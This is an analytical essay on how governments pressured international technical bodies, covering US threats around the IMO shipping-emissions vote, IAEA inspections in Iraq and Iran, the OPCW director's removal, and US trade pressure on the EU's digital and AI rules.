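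The threats then became much more specific. On 12 August four US cabinet departments warned of retaliation, and shortly before the October meeting the administration published a list of possible measures. Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025) summarises these as restrictions on port access and visas, port fees, penalties and sanctions. American officials also wrote to and telephoned supporters of the framework to threaten tariffs, according to e-mc2.gr's *Trump threatens vulnerable countries before key shipping emissions vote*. The day before the vote, the US ambassador to the UN called on other countries to "vote with us or face serious consequences", in a post quoted by Business Report (2025).

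The meeting opened in London on 14 October. Climate Home News (2025) described four days of procedural fighting, in which the American and Saudi side first tried to block the agenda and then to change how the rules would take effect. They wanted explicit acceptance, which requires governments to state their consent, instead of tacit acceptance, which treats silence as consent. The shipowners' association BIMCO, in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), considered this dispute crucial because the text contained fixed dates that assumed tacit acceptance. Under explicit acceptance, some requirements might have applied retroactively or never come into force.

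On the last day, Brazil asked for a vote on the framework itself. Singapore suggested adjourning, and Saudi Arabia called for a vote on that. The IMO's lawyers advised that a procedural motion had to be voted on first, according to Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* (2025). The motion to adjourn for a year passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight countries absent, so the vote Brazil had requested did not take place.

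According to Climate Home News, China, India, Colombia, Kenya, Liberia, the Bahamas, Panama and Saint Kitts and Nevis were April supporters that voted for the delay, while New Zealand, South Korea, Japan, Greece and Cyprus were supporters that abstained. Herbert Engineering's *MEPC ES2 Meeting Brief* adds Malta, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand but does not specify which of them abstained. The 49 votes against the delay included Pacific states that had abstained in April, so more than 14 of the 63 April supporters did not vote against it. The increase from 16 opponents in April to 57 votes for the delay in October is harder to interpret because the October count covered 127 countries and the April count only 104.

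### How the threats could have worked

The simplest way for the United States to influence the vote was to bypass the delegates and press their governments directly. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, said that he had spoken to officials in about 20 countries and had enlisted the secretaries of state and commerce to call others. A minister worried about tariffs could undo years of work by his own negotiators with one message to the delegation in London.

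A vote among many countries also makes each of them easier to coerce. Suppose a government values the framework at $100 million but sees only a 5% chance that its vote will decide the result. Voting for delay then has an expected cost of $5 million. If voting against delay would raise the chance of a $20 million port fee by 40 percentage points, that vote has an expected cost of $8 million, so the government gives in. It would have refused if it alone had decided the outcome. Dozens of governments can reason this way and together lose a rule they all wanted. The October vote was a roll call, so Washington could see how each country voted.

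Some of the threats were aimed at individuals. *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure* (Friedman, Bearak and Smialek) draws on interviews with nine American, European and developing-country diplomats involved in the talks. The diplomats said that American officials summoned some delegations to the US embassy in London and told Caribbean diplomats that they could be barred from the United States. A Jamaican negotiator was reportedly told he would never be able to visit the country again. The White House and the State Department denied that anyone had threatened or intimidated diplomats personally, but the administration's own published list included sanctions on officials who sponsored "activist-driven climate policies". The anonymous accounts are therefore needed only to show that Americans made such threats to particular people.

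A personal threat makes a delegate's interests differ from the country's. The delegate gains almost nothing if the framework passes, and may have relatives in the United States or hope for a posting there. Delegates can't change their government's vote, but they can advise the government to abstain, or argue less forcefully in the negotiations. Small countries are the most exposed because they may have only one or two people who know the subject. The United States later imposed visa bans over the EU's digital rules, and these also targeted individuals.

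Before the next session, the barrister Tim Owen and the Green Hydrogen Organisation, whose industry stands to gain from the framework, issued a *Call for all States to refrain from threats, intimidation or retaliatory measures* (Owen, 2026). They argued that international law entitles delegates to speak and act independently, and that governments may oppose a proposal but may not penalise delegates personally for their official work. They asked the IMO and Britain, its host country, to protect delegates, though neither controls American visas.

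The motion to adjourn let hesitant governments delay the framework without voting against it. Opponents could have defeated the framework outright with just over a third of the votes cast by parties to the relevant part of MARPOL, whereas adjournment required a majority of all the countries voting. They won the adjournment despite the higher threshold, probably because it was easier for governments to support. A government could avoid American retaliation and still tell its Pacific neighbours that it had not opposed the rules. Saudi Arabia presented the adjournment as a chance to "choose unity", according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* (2025). Lloyd's List reported that Brazil replied that adjournment amounted to rejection because all the dates in the text would need revising. A senior State Department official told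 Friedman and colleagues that working with Saudi Arabia had helped countries with reservations to vote against the agreement.

### The American case

The United States argued that the framework was a global tax that a UN body was imposing on American consumers without their consent. It had objected to letting the UN collect money from shipping before the October campaign. In a March 2026 submission described by National Law Review (2026), it said that the rules would push shipowners towards expensive fuels they could not reliably obtain and would make existing fleets less dependable. It wanted rules that avoided mandates and left every fuel available, including oil, gas and nuclear power. A White House spokeswoman said that it was the IMO that had been pressuring countries to accept a bad policy.

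Parts of this case had support well outside the US government. BIMCO noted that several governments had doubted whether a pollution treaty was the right place for such a charge, although the IMO's lawyers had advised that the parties could put it there. A fee that only offset a charge on American ships could also count as self-defence. But banning another country's sailors from coming ashore, or its negotiator from entering the United States, would not offset any cost to American shipping. Threatening these bans was coercion by the usual test, because access to American ports had not previously depended on how a country voted at the IMO.

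### Other explanations for the vote

Both sides had reasons to exaggerate what the threats achieved. American officials wanted credit for a victory, and the framework's supporters would rather blame bullying than admit that their coalition was weak. UCL's researchers first took the changed votes as evidence that the threats had worked (India Shipping News, *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*). After another week of talks, they were more cautious. They still called American and Saudi pressure central, but found the shift "difficult to decompose" (India Shipping News, *Post-mortem on IMO’s Net Zero Framework discussions*).

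In April, 63 of the organisation's 176 members voted for the draft, support that BIMCO considered "less than impressive" even then. The April vote was also easier, because a government with doubts could approve a draft to keep the talks going and hesitate when the next vote would make the rules binding. In October, several delegations said they did not want to adopt a charge while the guidelines on certifying fuels and paying rewards were unfinished. This objection is the most serious alternative to coercion as an explanation, because it would explain the change of position even if Washington had said nothing.

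The interests of oil producers explain much less of the change, because Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates had already voted against the framework in April. In October they contributed organisation and a motion that others could support.

Greece and Cyprus had their own reasons to waver. Greek shipowners control one of the world's largest fleets, and some have invested heavily in ships that run on liquefied natural gas, according to Dnews' *Greek Shipowners Get Reprieve as Global Shipping Climate Deal Is Delayed Again* (2026). In the weeks before the meeting, several large Greek and tanker companies broke with the main industry bodies, which supported the framework. The EU added to their doubts by not clearly promising to adjust its own shipping rules so that owners would not pay twice. But American port fees would also have hit these shipowners, so it is hard to separate the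 effect of the threat from that of the commercial objections.

Countries also disagreed about costs. The UN's trade body had found that every option would reduce world output somewhat, and exporters in Latin America and elsewhere feared higher freight charges. Countries could have raised the same objections in April, when Brazil, one of the most vocal critics of the earlier plan for a flat levy, voted for the compromise. Brazil then led the effort to adopt it in October.

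The votes fit coercion in some places and not in others. A European diplomat told Friedman and colleagues that the Philippines had been warned its sailors would lose access to American ports, and Herbert Engineering lists the Philippines among the supporters that did not maintain their support. Pacific negotiators were reportedly rattled as well, yet Pacific states mostly voted against the delay. They had far more to lose from rising seas, so giving in would have done them more harm. Japan and South Korea, both American allies, abstained, which is consistent with Daniel Drezner's argument about friendly targets. China's vote does not fit that argument, under which rivals should resist.

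If four of the 57 had voted the other way, the vote would have tied at 53 and the motion would have failed. American pressure therefore needed to move only four countries to decide the adjournment, and it very probably did. Whether the framework would otherwise have passed is much less certain. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) describes defeat as a strong possibility, in which case the delay may have saved the framework. Singapore, which first suggested adjourning, had also written the proposal that the April compromise was based on.

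### The framework in 2026

The talks recovered quickly, and within a week many countries that had resisted adoption were negotiating the details constructively. At a working group in April 2026, 39 countries, including some that had voted for the delay, discussed how to collect and spend the revenue, and only four refused to discuss the carbon price, according to Sea and Job. At the committee's next full session, which ended on 1 May, 59 states accepted the original text as the basis for further work, according to World Ports' *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*.

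American opposition had not eased. Before the session, the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission had promised to use the agency's enforcement powers against any measure that raised costs for American shippers. But governments did not have to cast a binding vote in May. The threats may have deterred governments from voting for the framework without changing what they thought of it. Alternatively, the progress on the guidelines may have reassured countries whose doubts had been genuine. The 2026 record is consistent with either explanation.

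Washington did win a concession that spring when the committee agreed to consider alternative proposals, including some without a carbon price, alongside the original text. The State Department called this a success, as Schuler reported in *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (2026). The department named Liberia and Panama among its partners. Their ship registries matter because, under the tonnage rule, written objections can block a text even after it wins two-thirds of the votes.

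By September, observers thought at least two-thirds of states favoured a central system for charging ships and collecting the money, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). Five days of talks in late November still failed to settle the emission limits and the financial terms. The committee dropped the special session planned for 4 December. Arab News reported that any alternative text would need approval in April 2027 before governments could adopt it that October.

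The link between the American threats and this second delay is weaker. Wars had disrupted oil supplies in the meantime and made governments more anxious about energy. Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, said that the situation had changed over the previous 18 months.

### What the technical delegates and the secretariat could influence

The technical delegates kept their seats, and PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) reports that nearly 1,400 people registered for the November talks. But the delegates and the IMO's staff had less control over the agenda. For four days in October 2025, they argued about procedure on terms set by the American and Saudi delegations. The lawyers' advice on the order of voting, however correct, determined which question the meeting would decide. The Maritime Executive reported that the secretariat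 itself had suggested the adjournment vote, but the other detailed accounts credit Singapore and Saudi Arabia.

Regulators had the most influence on the text. The committee's chair, Harry Conway of Liberia, put forward the draft from which negotiators worked out the April compromise. That compromise was still the main negotiating text a year later, although his own government had voted for delay. Expert advice did not settle the main choice, which was whether to adopt a levy. The UN trade body's analysis found that a levy of $150–300 a tonne, combined with a fuel standard and payments to poor countries, would reduce world output least, and more than 60 countries supported a levy before the April session. But even before the threats became serious, Brazil had dismissed the findings as "nonsensical" and negotiators had dropped the levy because its opponents would not change their position.

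Neither the delegates nor the secretariat visibly affected the decision itself. Dominguez had publicly defended the process and expected the framework to pass. The framework has not been adopted and may never be, but the working groups have been preparing guidelines for it on questions such as how to measure a fuel's emissions from production to use.

The committee continued its ordinary rule-making after the October adjournment. The adjournment had also delayed three uncontroversial amendments in the same package, including stricter air pollution limits for ships in the north-east Atlantic. BIMCO called these "hostage" amendments and expected governments to bring them back separately. At its session the following spring, the committee adopted the Atlantic limits, which take effect in 2028, but left the carbon price unresolved.

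## Military force and technical inspectors: Iraq and Iran

At the IMO, governments that supported the climate rules risked tariffs, port fees and visa bans. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have had to work while other governments threatened to bomb, or were bombing, the country under inspection. This happened in Iraq in 2002–03 and has been happening in Iran since June 2025. The agency's findings did not visibly restrain the attackers in either country, but the terms that the United States and Iran drafted in June 2026 to end their war included a role for it.

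### How the IAEA reaches a finding

A country that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration by measuring the material, taking samples and reading the records. The agency's staff, called the secretariat, can report that they found uranium where the country had declared none, or that they can't account for some of the country's nuclear material.

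A Board of Governors made up of 35 member states decides whether the country has broken its agreement, and that decision is political. Under the agency's statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the UN Security Council, but in practice it chooses when. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, postponed the report three times, and made it only in September 2026, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The Security Council then needs nine votes, and no veto from a permanent member, to order anything. A government that intends to use force can bypass both bodies.

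### What the inspectors found in Iraq

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, after a four-year absence, with new powers under Security Council Resolution 1441. The IAEA handled nuclear questions, and a separate UN commission under Hans Blix handled missiles and chemical and biological weapons. By 7 March 2003, when the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, spoke to the Council, his staff had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. His statement, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, discussed the two best-known pieces of evidence for a revived Iraqi bomb programme.

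Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. American officials said the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and Iraq said they were for rockets. The precision Iraq had demanded looked suspicious for a simple rocket. The IAEA assembled experts in centrifuge manufacturing, who examined design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples. They found that Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, and that a series of committees had changed them as attempts to copy the rockets went badly. The team concluded that the tubes were probably not meant for centrifuges and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way.

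Several governments also supplied documents that pointed to a sale of uranium by Niger to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. The inspectors compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with letters from Niger's government and concluded that the documents were not authentic, and outside experts agreed. ElBaradei told the Council that the allegations based on them were unfounded. He said that after three months the agency had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

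The United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and reported in 2004 that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme after 1991, which confirmed the assessment of Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Why correct findings did not stop the invasion

The findings did impress some members of the Security Council. Germany's foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, said there had been great progress on the nuclear file and saw no need for a second resolution, according to the UN Security Council's record of the meeting. But Germany, France and Russia had proposed longer and tougher inspections on 24 February, so ElBaradei's report supported a position they already held. The United States and Britain did not get the second resolution they wanted and went to war without it.

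The nuclear allegation was also only one of the charges against Iraq. Questions about chemical and biological weapons remained open, and even Fischer conceded that Iraq was not yet cooperating as fully as the UN demanded. A government that wanted to invade could accept everything ElBaradei said about the tubes and cite nerve gas as its reason instead.

American leaders did not accept it, however. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, reminded the Council that the IAEA had nearly cleared Iraq in 1991, shortly before the discovery of a large secret programme. Nine days later, Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. A past failure of this kind damages an inspector's authority. If a government is 70% sure that a country has a secret programme and believes that inspectors would miss such a programme half the time, it should still be 54% sure after a clean report.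 If it believed they would miss only one in ten, its confidence should fall to 19%.

This explanation assumes that the inspectors' findings could have changed the American government's mind. If the government had decided to remove Saddam Hussein whatever the inspectors found, their reliability made no difference. Syria's foreign minister complained at the same meeting that some people seemed to think the troops could not go back to barracks empty-handed.

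Before the invasion, the threat of force helped the inspectors. ElBaradei said that Iraq had become more cooperative in the previous three weeks, "possibly as a result of ever-increasing pressure by the international community". Iraqi scientists had begun to agree to interviews without an escort or a tape recorder. But cooperating on nuclear matters did not visibly protect Iraq, so it had little reason to keep giving in.

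### The removal of José Bustani

A year earlier, the United States had used its funding as leverage against the head of another inspection agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the treaty banning those weapons. On 22 April 2002, OPCW member states dismissed its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, three years before his term ended. According to an OPCW official cited in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002), the United States paid 22% of the budget and had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if he stayed.

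The American ambassador to the OPCW, Don Mahley, was blunter in private. *Informal report of Monday's meeting* (Mills, 2002) describes a March session where he told American staff that the United States would provide no more money unless Bustani resigned, and that Washington was prepared to "bring the Organization down". This is one person's unofficial account, but it is consistent with public events. The threat was coercion by the usual test, because other members had every reason to expect the United States to pay its dues. It put more pressure on those members than on Bustani, since only they could dismiss him.

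The voting rules mattered as much as they did at the IMO. American diplomats first took a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council, where 17 members voted for it, 5 voted against and 18 abstained. It failed because it needed two-thirds of all the Council's members, as the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* explains. Washington then called a special session of the whole membership, where the motion needed only two-thirds of those present and voting, so abstentions no longer counted against it. It passed by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Support had risen only from 43% to 49% of the countries taking part, and the 48 votes that removed the Director-General came from a third of the treaty's 145 members.

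American officials accused Bustani of mismanaging the OPCW's finances, which had left it able to carry out only 55% of that year's planned inspections. Bustani blamed the cuts on an inadequate budget that the United States had imposed. The officials also objected that he had offered his inspectors for work in Iraq, which they considered the Security Council's business. He had also tried to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US diplomatic might irks nations*, and has since argued that this was the real reason for his removal.

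His explanation is plausible but incomplete. In February 2001, long before the crisis over Iraq, the British ambassador and other major funders had complained to him about cuts to inspections, according to a government minister's answer to Parliament (Hansard, 2002). The threat to stop paying is much better established than the motive for it.

The tribunal later set aside Bustani's dismissal, according to *Casenote*, a legal commentary on the case. By then the OPCW had a new head, so the ruling did not restore his influence. His removal did not deter ElBaradei, who contradicted Washington in front of the Security Council less than a year later. In 2005 the United States tried to deny ElBaradei a third term, but it found too little support and gave up.

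### Iran: strikes, a memorandum and no access

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. This chronology comes from the agency's November 2026 report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian.

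Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%, and by the IAEA's measure, Iran's stock would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran knows how much survived, although the IAEA believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

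In September 2025, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, signed an agreement with Iran in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Grossi told the agency's Board that it covered every facility, including the bombed ones. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the agreement gave inspectors no access and that access would require further negotiation, according to Daily Sabah's *New cooperation framework with Iran to cover 'all facilities'* (2025). Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites that autumn. Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution calling for regular reports on Iran's uranium.

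The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire followed in April, and in June Washington and Tehran agreed on a 14-point memorandum mediated by Pakistan and Qatar. *US releases official agreement with Iran*, by Treene, Liptak and Salem, includes the full text. Paragraph 8 left the fate of the enriched uranium to a later agreement but required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute it on site "under the supervision of the IAEA". An earlier draft had no such language.

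Diluting, or down-blending, means mixing highly enriched uranium with less enriched uranium. The memorandum set no target enrichment level. Diluting 440.9 kg from 60% to 3.67%, the limit in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, would take about 8.4 tonnes of natural uranium. Inspectors would have to measure the material before and after mixing. They would also have to confirm that Iran had brought all of it, which they can't do without knowing what survived the bombing.

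The memorandum was less favorable to the agency's Board. In paragraph 7, the United States committed to ending the Board's resolutions against Iran, along with UN and American sanctions, as part of a final deal. A week earlier, the Board had voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand that Iran account for its uranium and admit inspectors, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* (2026). The commitment made the inspectors' findings something Washington could trade, although it would still need other Board members' votes to end the resolutions.

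On 24 June, Grossi said that inspections would go ahead and that he was working on the arrangements, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Within weeks, the United States and Iran were fighting again over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump declared the memorandum dead on 7 July, and the 60 days for reaching a final deal ran out on 17 August, according to the newsletter Savage Minds' *Iran-US Peace Deal Expires*. In the meantime, Iran had suspended its commitments, its deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi said in Daily Pakistan's *Iran officially suspends Islamabad MoU, escalating attacks in Gulf*. The IAEA had not supervised any dilution.

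Iran's stated terms for readmitting inspectors have shifted since then. In August, its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, wanted an approved protocol for wartime inspections, according to the state broadcaster PressTV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. On 15 November, Gharibabadi ruled out access until Iran's conditions were met and the war had permanently ended, La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reported. Two weeks later, Eslami said the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

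The Board's main response was to vote on 9 September, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. A similar report in 2006 led to UN sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any action by the Council, so Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) described action as unlikely. In November the agency reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons work, and suggested "incremental steps" towards inspections. As of early December, the inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites and had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant since the war began.

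### Influence on the war and influence on the settlement

Nash's bargaining model can explain why two governments that paid so little attention to inspectors when choosing to fight would want them in the settlement. Inspectors can increase the gain from an agreement by making its promises believable, even though they can't shift the disagreement point (what each side gets without a deal) as bombing does.

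Suppose the United States values the dilution of Iran's uranium at 100, and would grant the sanctions relief Iran wants in return only for something it values above 50. If it sees only a 40% chance that Iran would dilute the uranium without inspections, Iran's promise is worth 40 and the United States refuses. If inspections raise the chance to 90%, the promise is worth 90 and a deal becomes possible. Inspections also benefit Iran, which needs someone other governments believe to confirm its compliance and would be very unlikely to accept American soldiers in that role. Any agreement that depended on inspecting AI developers would raise the same problem of finding inspectors whom both sides accept.

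An inspector's value in a settlement depends on how the war ends. In Iraq, the invaders overthrew the government, so there was no Iraqi promise left to check. ElBaradei asked for his agency, the IAEA, to return, calling it the only organisation with the legal power to verify Iraq's nuclear status, according to UN News' *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told*. The United States mostly relied on its own search teams. Iran's government survived, and Washington needed an agreement with it.

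The 2015 deal with Iran is better evidence for this distinction than the 2026 memorandum, because inspectors monitored Iran's enrichment under it for years. They repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States withdrew in 2018 anyway. The agency could establish whether Iran was complying, but it had no way to make Washington value compliance enough to stay in the deal.

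By that standard, the agency's role in the memorandum had little substance. The promised supervision never took place, so the promise shows what the two governments wanted but is very little evidence that the agency had influence. In the agency's defence, the memorandum collapsed over shipping and air strikes, and the clauses on sanctions and reconstruction failed along with the one on uranium. Iranian leaders still present inspections as part of an eventual agreement.

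The more Washington wants to know what happened to Iran's uranium, the more Iran can demand in exchange for giving inspectors access. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has little to offer, since it can't end a blockade or promise that nobody will bomb the sites again. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's Board in June 2025 that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law. Iran wants him to condemn the strikes on its own sites, but doing so would set him against some of the agency's most powerful members.

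### Did the agency help to justify the strikes?

Iran accuses the IAEA of aiding the attacks. Grossi has rejected this, saying that no one could believe an IAEA report would trigger military action (Massoud, 2025, *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran*). The Board's finding came a day before the first Israeli strikes, but it is unlikely to have caused them, because a campaign on that scale takes far longer than a day to prepare.

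It could still have made the attack easier to defend. The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2 December 2026) argued that the uranium stockpile and Iran's refusal to account for it were the reason for the strikes. The figure for the stockpile's size comes from the agency itself. Governments that want to attack can cite an alarming report and, as in Iraq, dismiss a reassuring one. Inspectors failed to prevent the use of force in both countries, but in Iran they may have unintentionally made it easier to justify.

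The strikes also created a new argument for further strikes. They ended the inspections, and the agency lost track of Iran's uranium, which is now a reason to fear that Iran is building a bomb. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained in November that the agency had been unable to account for the stockpile for a year and a half, according to The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026). Speculation about another attack was growing at the time.

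Iran's security argument deserves more weight than its critics give it. Gharibabadi suggested that the real purpose of an inspection was probably to find out how well American weapons had worked. Even if that is unfair to the inspectors, a public report on which underground halls survived would show the US Air Force which targets remained. But Iran's safeguards agreement has no clause that suspends inspections during a war, and a government that wanted to hide uranium would make the same argument. Wartime inspections probably need rules on who sees the results and when, and the IAEA and Iran have not agreed on any.

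### The agency's influence in the two countries

| Kind of influence | Iraq, 2002–03 | Iran, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Having a seat | Yes: ElBaradei briefed foreign ministers at the Security Council | Yes at the Board and the Council; its part in drafting the memorandum is unclear |
| Setting the agenda | Little: governments supplied the main allegations | Considerable: it raised the undeclared sites and measured the stockpile |
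| Shaping the text | None visible | Possible: the final memorandum gained a supervision clause |
| Affecting the decision | None visible on the invasion; some support for governments that opposed it | No restraint on the strikes; perhaps some help in justifying them |
| Carrying out the agreement | Inspections worked until the war, then stopped | A promised role, with no uranium diluted so far |

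The supervision clause is the hardest entry to judge because the change from the draft doesn't show who sought it. Grossi may have asked for the clause, or American negotiators may have wanted something concrete on uranium to present to their critics at home.

The agency's influence on the agenda is clearer. Governments on both sides of the dispute know the size of the stockpile they are arguing about mainly from the agency's work, and Grossi can still shape the discussion from outside. He told the Security Council on 28 October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025. But the agency's figure of 440.9 kg of uranium dates from before the first bombs fell, and no inspector has been able to check it since.

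## Market access as power: the EU's AI rules under trade threats

Any company that wants to sell AI to the EU's 450 million people has to follow EU law, so the EU's AI Office does not need a foreign government's consent, as the IAEA's inspectors did to enter Iran. The office is part of the European Commission, which on 2 August 2026 gained the power to enforce that law against the developers of the most capable models, most of them American. By then the US government had been threatening the EU over its technology rules for a year.

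### How a large market binds foreign companies

The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this kind of power the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and developed the argument in a 2020 book of the same name. Companies that adapt to EU rules often apply them worldwide, even where no law or treaty requires it. Bradford sets out five conditions for this effect. The market must be too large to abandon. The government must be able to enforce its rules, and it must want stricter ones than other governments do. The rules must cover something that can't easily move elsewhere, such as consumers rather than capital. A single worldwide standard must also be cheaper for companies than separate versions.

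Suppose an AI company makes €2 billion a year in the EU and would spend €200 million on complying with its rules. It stays and complies. It keeps the same safety measures elsewhere if dropping them would save less than running two versions would cost. If running two versions would cost €80 million and dropping the measures outside the EU would save €50 million, the company keeps them everywhere. If dropping them would save €150 million, it sells a version without them outside the EU.

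AI meets the last condition only in part. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities before selling it in Europe has, in effect, tested it for everyone who uses it. Features are easier to separate by region, and in 2024 Apple and Meta held AI features back from Europe while offering them in the United States. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are largely about testing and managing risk, so they are more likely to spread beyond Europe than its rules on how a European employer may use hiring software.

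Bradford's conditions describe a contest between a regulator and a company. A company that can't afford to leave the market can instead ask its own government to threaten the EU. The dispute is then between governments, and Europe depends on American chips, cloud services and models. Critics conclude that the Brussels effect will fail for AI. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* describes a drift towards "managed interdependence", in which the United States has more leverage and the two sides bargain case by case. In the trade deal of August 2025, for example, the EU said it intended to buy $40 billion of American AI chips.

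The objection is strong but incomplete, because Europe controls a hub too. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that every advanced chip factory needs. A ban on selling AI to Europe would also cost the American company in the example its €2 billion. In Nash's model, Washington gains from threatening such a ban only if Europe would lose more from it than the United States would.

### The American threats, in order

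The trade deal, published on 21 August 2025, capped most American tariffs on EU goods at 15%. Four days later, President Trump threatened further tariffs and limits on American chip exports against any country that kept digital taxes, digital services laws or digital market rules. The EU has two such laws. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how the largest platforms treat smaller competitors, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to deal with illegal content and some other risks.

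In Brussels on 24 November 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington would settle the dispute over its 50% tariffs on steel and aluminium if the EU took a more balanced approach to digital regulation. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called this blackmail. It is less clear whether it was coercion. The United States had put those tariffs on nearly every country, mainly to protect its own producers, so offering to lower them for a concession looks like ordinary issue linkage. It would be coercion if Washington was ready to lower them anyway but kept them for leverage.

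In December the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the DSA, and the US warnings became more specific. On 16 December the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several, including SAP, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States over what it called censorship. Four worked for campaign groups, and the fifth was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the DSA. Breton had left office in 2024, so barring him makes more sense as a warning to the officials who now enforce the law than as an attempt to change his decisions.

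In June 2026 EU governments approved the tariff cuts they had promised in the deal, and Washington moved on to regulation. The US ambassador, Andrew Puzder, called non-tariff barriers "the tough part", according to Mint. Some American demands were for changes to EU law or exemptions for American companies. The complaints covered the DMA, the DSA and rules on deforestation, methane and carbon. In July a group of US lawmakers asked Trump to investigate the DMA and DSA under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which allows retaliation, including tariffs, against foreign practices that Washington judges unfair (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Days later, after the Commission had fined Google €890 million under the DMA, Trump said there would be an investigation (Ingham, 2026, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*).

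Four months later, the US Trade Representative's office was still only preparing the Section 301 investigation of digital rules, according to a Politico story cited in SBS's *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토*. The office proposed new tariffs on the EU in November, but over excess factory capacity, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Proposes Additional Section 301 Tariffs On 13 Countries* (2026) explains.

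None of these threats named the AI Act, though American officials had criticised it. Vice-President JD Vance attacked Europe's emphasis on AI safety at the Paris summit in February 2025. That April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to a draft code of practice, which developers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The letter contained no threat of a penalty, and the Commission published the code in July. But the phrase "digital rules" was vague, and officials in Brussels could not be sure that it excluded AI.

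### The American case against the rules

Many Americans see EU technology law as a trade barrier presented as safety regulation. *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), a Townhall opinion article, argues that Europe fines American companies for outperforming its own and then spends public money on European rivals. Its best evidence is a remark by France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, who described a Google antitrust fine of roughly $5 billion as "a new revenue stream". The lawmakers who wrote to Trump complained that the rules fall disproportionately on Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon, though the Commission denies that it discriminates.

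Five of the first six companies that the Commission placed under the DMA's rules, in September 2023, are American. But the law selects companies by size, and the largest platforms in Europe are American, so the count alone doesn't prove that the EU meant to target American companies.

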